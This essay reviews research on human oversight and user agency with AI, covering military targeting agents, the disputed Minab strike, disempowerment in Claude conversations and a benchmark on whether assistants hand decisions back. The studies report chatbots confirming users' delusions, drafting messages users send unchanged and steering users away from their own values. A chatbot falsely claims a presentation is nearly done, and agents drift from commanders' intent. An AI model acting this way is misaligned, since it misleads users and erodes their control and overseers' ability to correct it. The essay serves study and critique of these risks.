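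In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable but argues that institutions can allow for this, as democracies do when they limit the power of officials. Berger and colleagues brought in a second person whenever the first disagreed with an AI, and their results suggest that such designs can work.

These replies narrow Green's argument without refuting it. They give reasons to keep people involved and suggest ways to make their oversight more effective, but they don't show that one reviewer with a minute per case will catch many errors. Green's proposal would also allow oversight that had passed a realistic test. His criticism applies most strongly to rules that assume oversight works.

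### Who decides on a military target?

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes a similar argument about weapons. Armed forces collect more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted messages than people can examine, so they use software to combine them into one picture. Davidovic considers what would happen if agents built on language models did this work. A commander might tell an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent would break the task into steps, direct sensors, choose which reports to believe and judge when to consult a person.

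Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have gone. She describes Lattice, a battle-management platform from the company Anduril, but says there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. She has better evidence of what armed forces intend. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US defence department promises to develop agents for battle management and decision support.

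Her argument starts from the minimum requirement that human judgement, whatever people want it for, should at least help explain why one target was hit and another was not. Much of that explanation lies in the data used to identify the target. If an agent selected and interpreted that data, it has already settled the most important features of the picture the officer judges when approving the strike. The officer's approval is still necessary, but it explains little about why that target was hit.

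Davidovic uses a comparison to answer the objection that a human still decides. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the innocent suspect. She made the formal decision, but the main explanation for the mistake is what the officer left out.

The comparison shows that a final decision can have little content, but not that it must. A good prosecutor asks whether there is an alibi, and an officer with a separate map might see that a proposed target is a school. If the officer then stops the strike, their judgement explains the outcome. Commanders have always depended on other people to select information for them, but when an agent does the selecting, there may be no analyst who understood the selection and can answer for it. An agent might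 still meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions if it reliably followed the commander's reasons and someone understood its limits. Davidovic doubts this, because the agent keeps reinterpreting its instructions as circumstances change. She argues from how such agents work in general, not from tests of how often they depart from a commander's intent.

She thinks close supervision would not solve the problem, because people could keep up with such an agent only by using another AI to watch it. She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome. She calls people's involvement "window dressing" where they can't influence the result.

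### The strike on Minab

Disputed accounts of a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, show how little a final human approval can reveal about human control. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each.

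Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

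Each explanation would mean a different failure of control, though a human could have made the final decision in all three cases. If the intelligence was out of date, the officer who approved the strike may have had no way of knowing that the building was a school, whether software or a person supplied the record. If someone ignored warnings, the process failed to respond to an obvious reason to stop, but it should be possible to say who was responsible. If officers relied too much on the AI, they may not have understood its limits, the kind of gap Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

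### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in everyday chats

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice nearly always keep the formal authority to ignore it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that these people were losing control in other ways. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

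They define someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Following advice or losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Because a person's real values are rarely clear from a conversation, the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm, on a scale from none to severe. For example, they rated the potential as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, or if a user systematically left moral judgements to it. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

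| Share of conversations | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. The 0.018% is about 270 conversations in the sample. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

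Averages over all conversations also hide large differences between subjects. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of the total. In the worrying conversations about beliefs, Claude rarely invented facts and more often agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected. In conversations about actions, it often wrote complete messages that users seemed to send unchanged, and some of these users later said things like "it wasn't me".

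The classification could have missed cases. A smaller model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and in tests it also discarded just over 10% of those with moderate or severe ratings. The researchers could see signs of harm only if users mentioned them in the same conversation. Someone who regretted a message a week later, or never realised that a belief was false, would not appear in the figures. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their rates of actual harm a likely lower bound.

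The 0.076% could also be too high. The main classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, confusing moderate with severe still counts as within one level. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers also found that in some conversations flagged for submission to the AI, users were instead making Claude call them "Master".

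In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its model to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Conversations with this potential also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

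### Do assistants hand important decisions back?

An assistant could protect its users' control by declining to make major decisions for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 500 simulated requests written by GPT-4.1. In each, a user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, gives a reason why the model should decide, such as stress, and promises to act on the answer. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies and deducted points for taking over the decision.

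| Developer | Average score for handing decisions back |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

The average across all models was 39.2%. Scores differed greatly even between models from the same company, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini at 2.1% and o3 at 48.8%. o3 also graded the replies, including its own, but three other models that graded most of the same replies ranked the assistants in much the same order. The newest models tested, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

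A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The user formally keeps the decision, but a stressed user who has promised to follow the answer may in effect hand it to the model. Refusing to recommend anything isn't always better, since a person may want a frank opinion to argue with. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

An assistant can also tell users that a choice is theirs while pushing them towards values other than their own. In another part of the test, users stated an unusual value, such as a strong preference for palindromes, and had to choose between it and a conventional benefit, such as money. Anthropic's models scored lowest here, at 25.1%, because they often steered users towards the conventional benefit.

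### Feeling more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), by Beacock, Xu and colleagues, describes a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers, most of them at Google or the research firm Gemic, collected video diaries in 2025 and visited people at home or at work. Participants most often reported that chatbots gave them a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives.

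This feeling seemed to matter more to them than accuracy. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to write it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including escaping a religious cult.

People whose lives were unstable tended to report the largest gains, while some confident people in stable circumstances reported none. Even enthusiastic users worried about losing their abilities, and few felt any more able to influence employers, governments or the technology itself. Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the gains may not be real or may not last. Their participants were unusually heavy users, and interviews can't establish what caused the changes they described.

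The feeling of control is hard to reconcile with the findings on Claude. One participant, whom the researchers call Angela, credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired, and felt that it had transformed her life. Sharma and colleagues found users who ended relationships after accepting Claude's verdict on a partner, so they would see a risk in some conversations that lead to a breakup. Whether such a decision is the user's own depends partly on what they would have done if the chatbot had answered differently, and researchers can't learn that from an interview or a record of the conversation.
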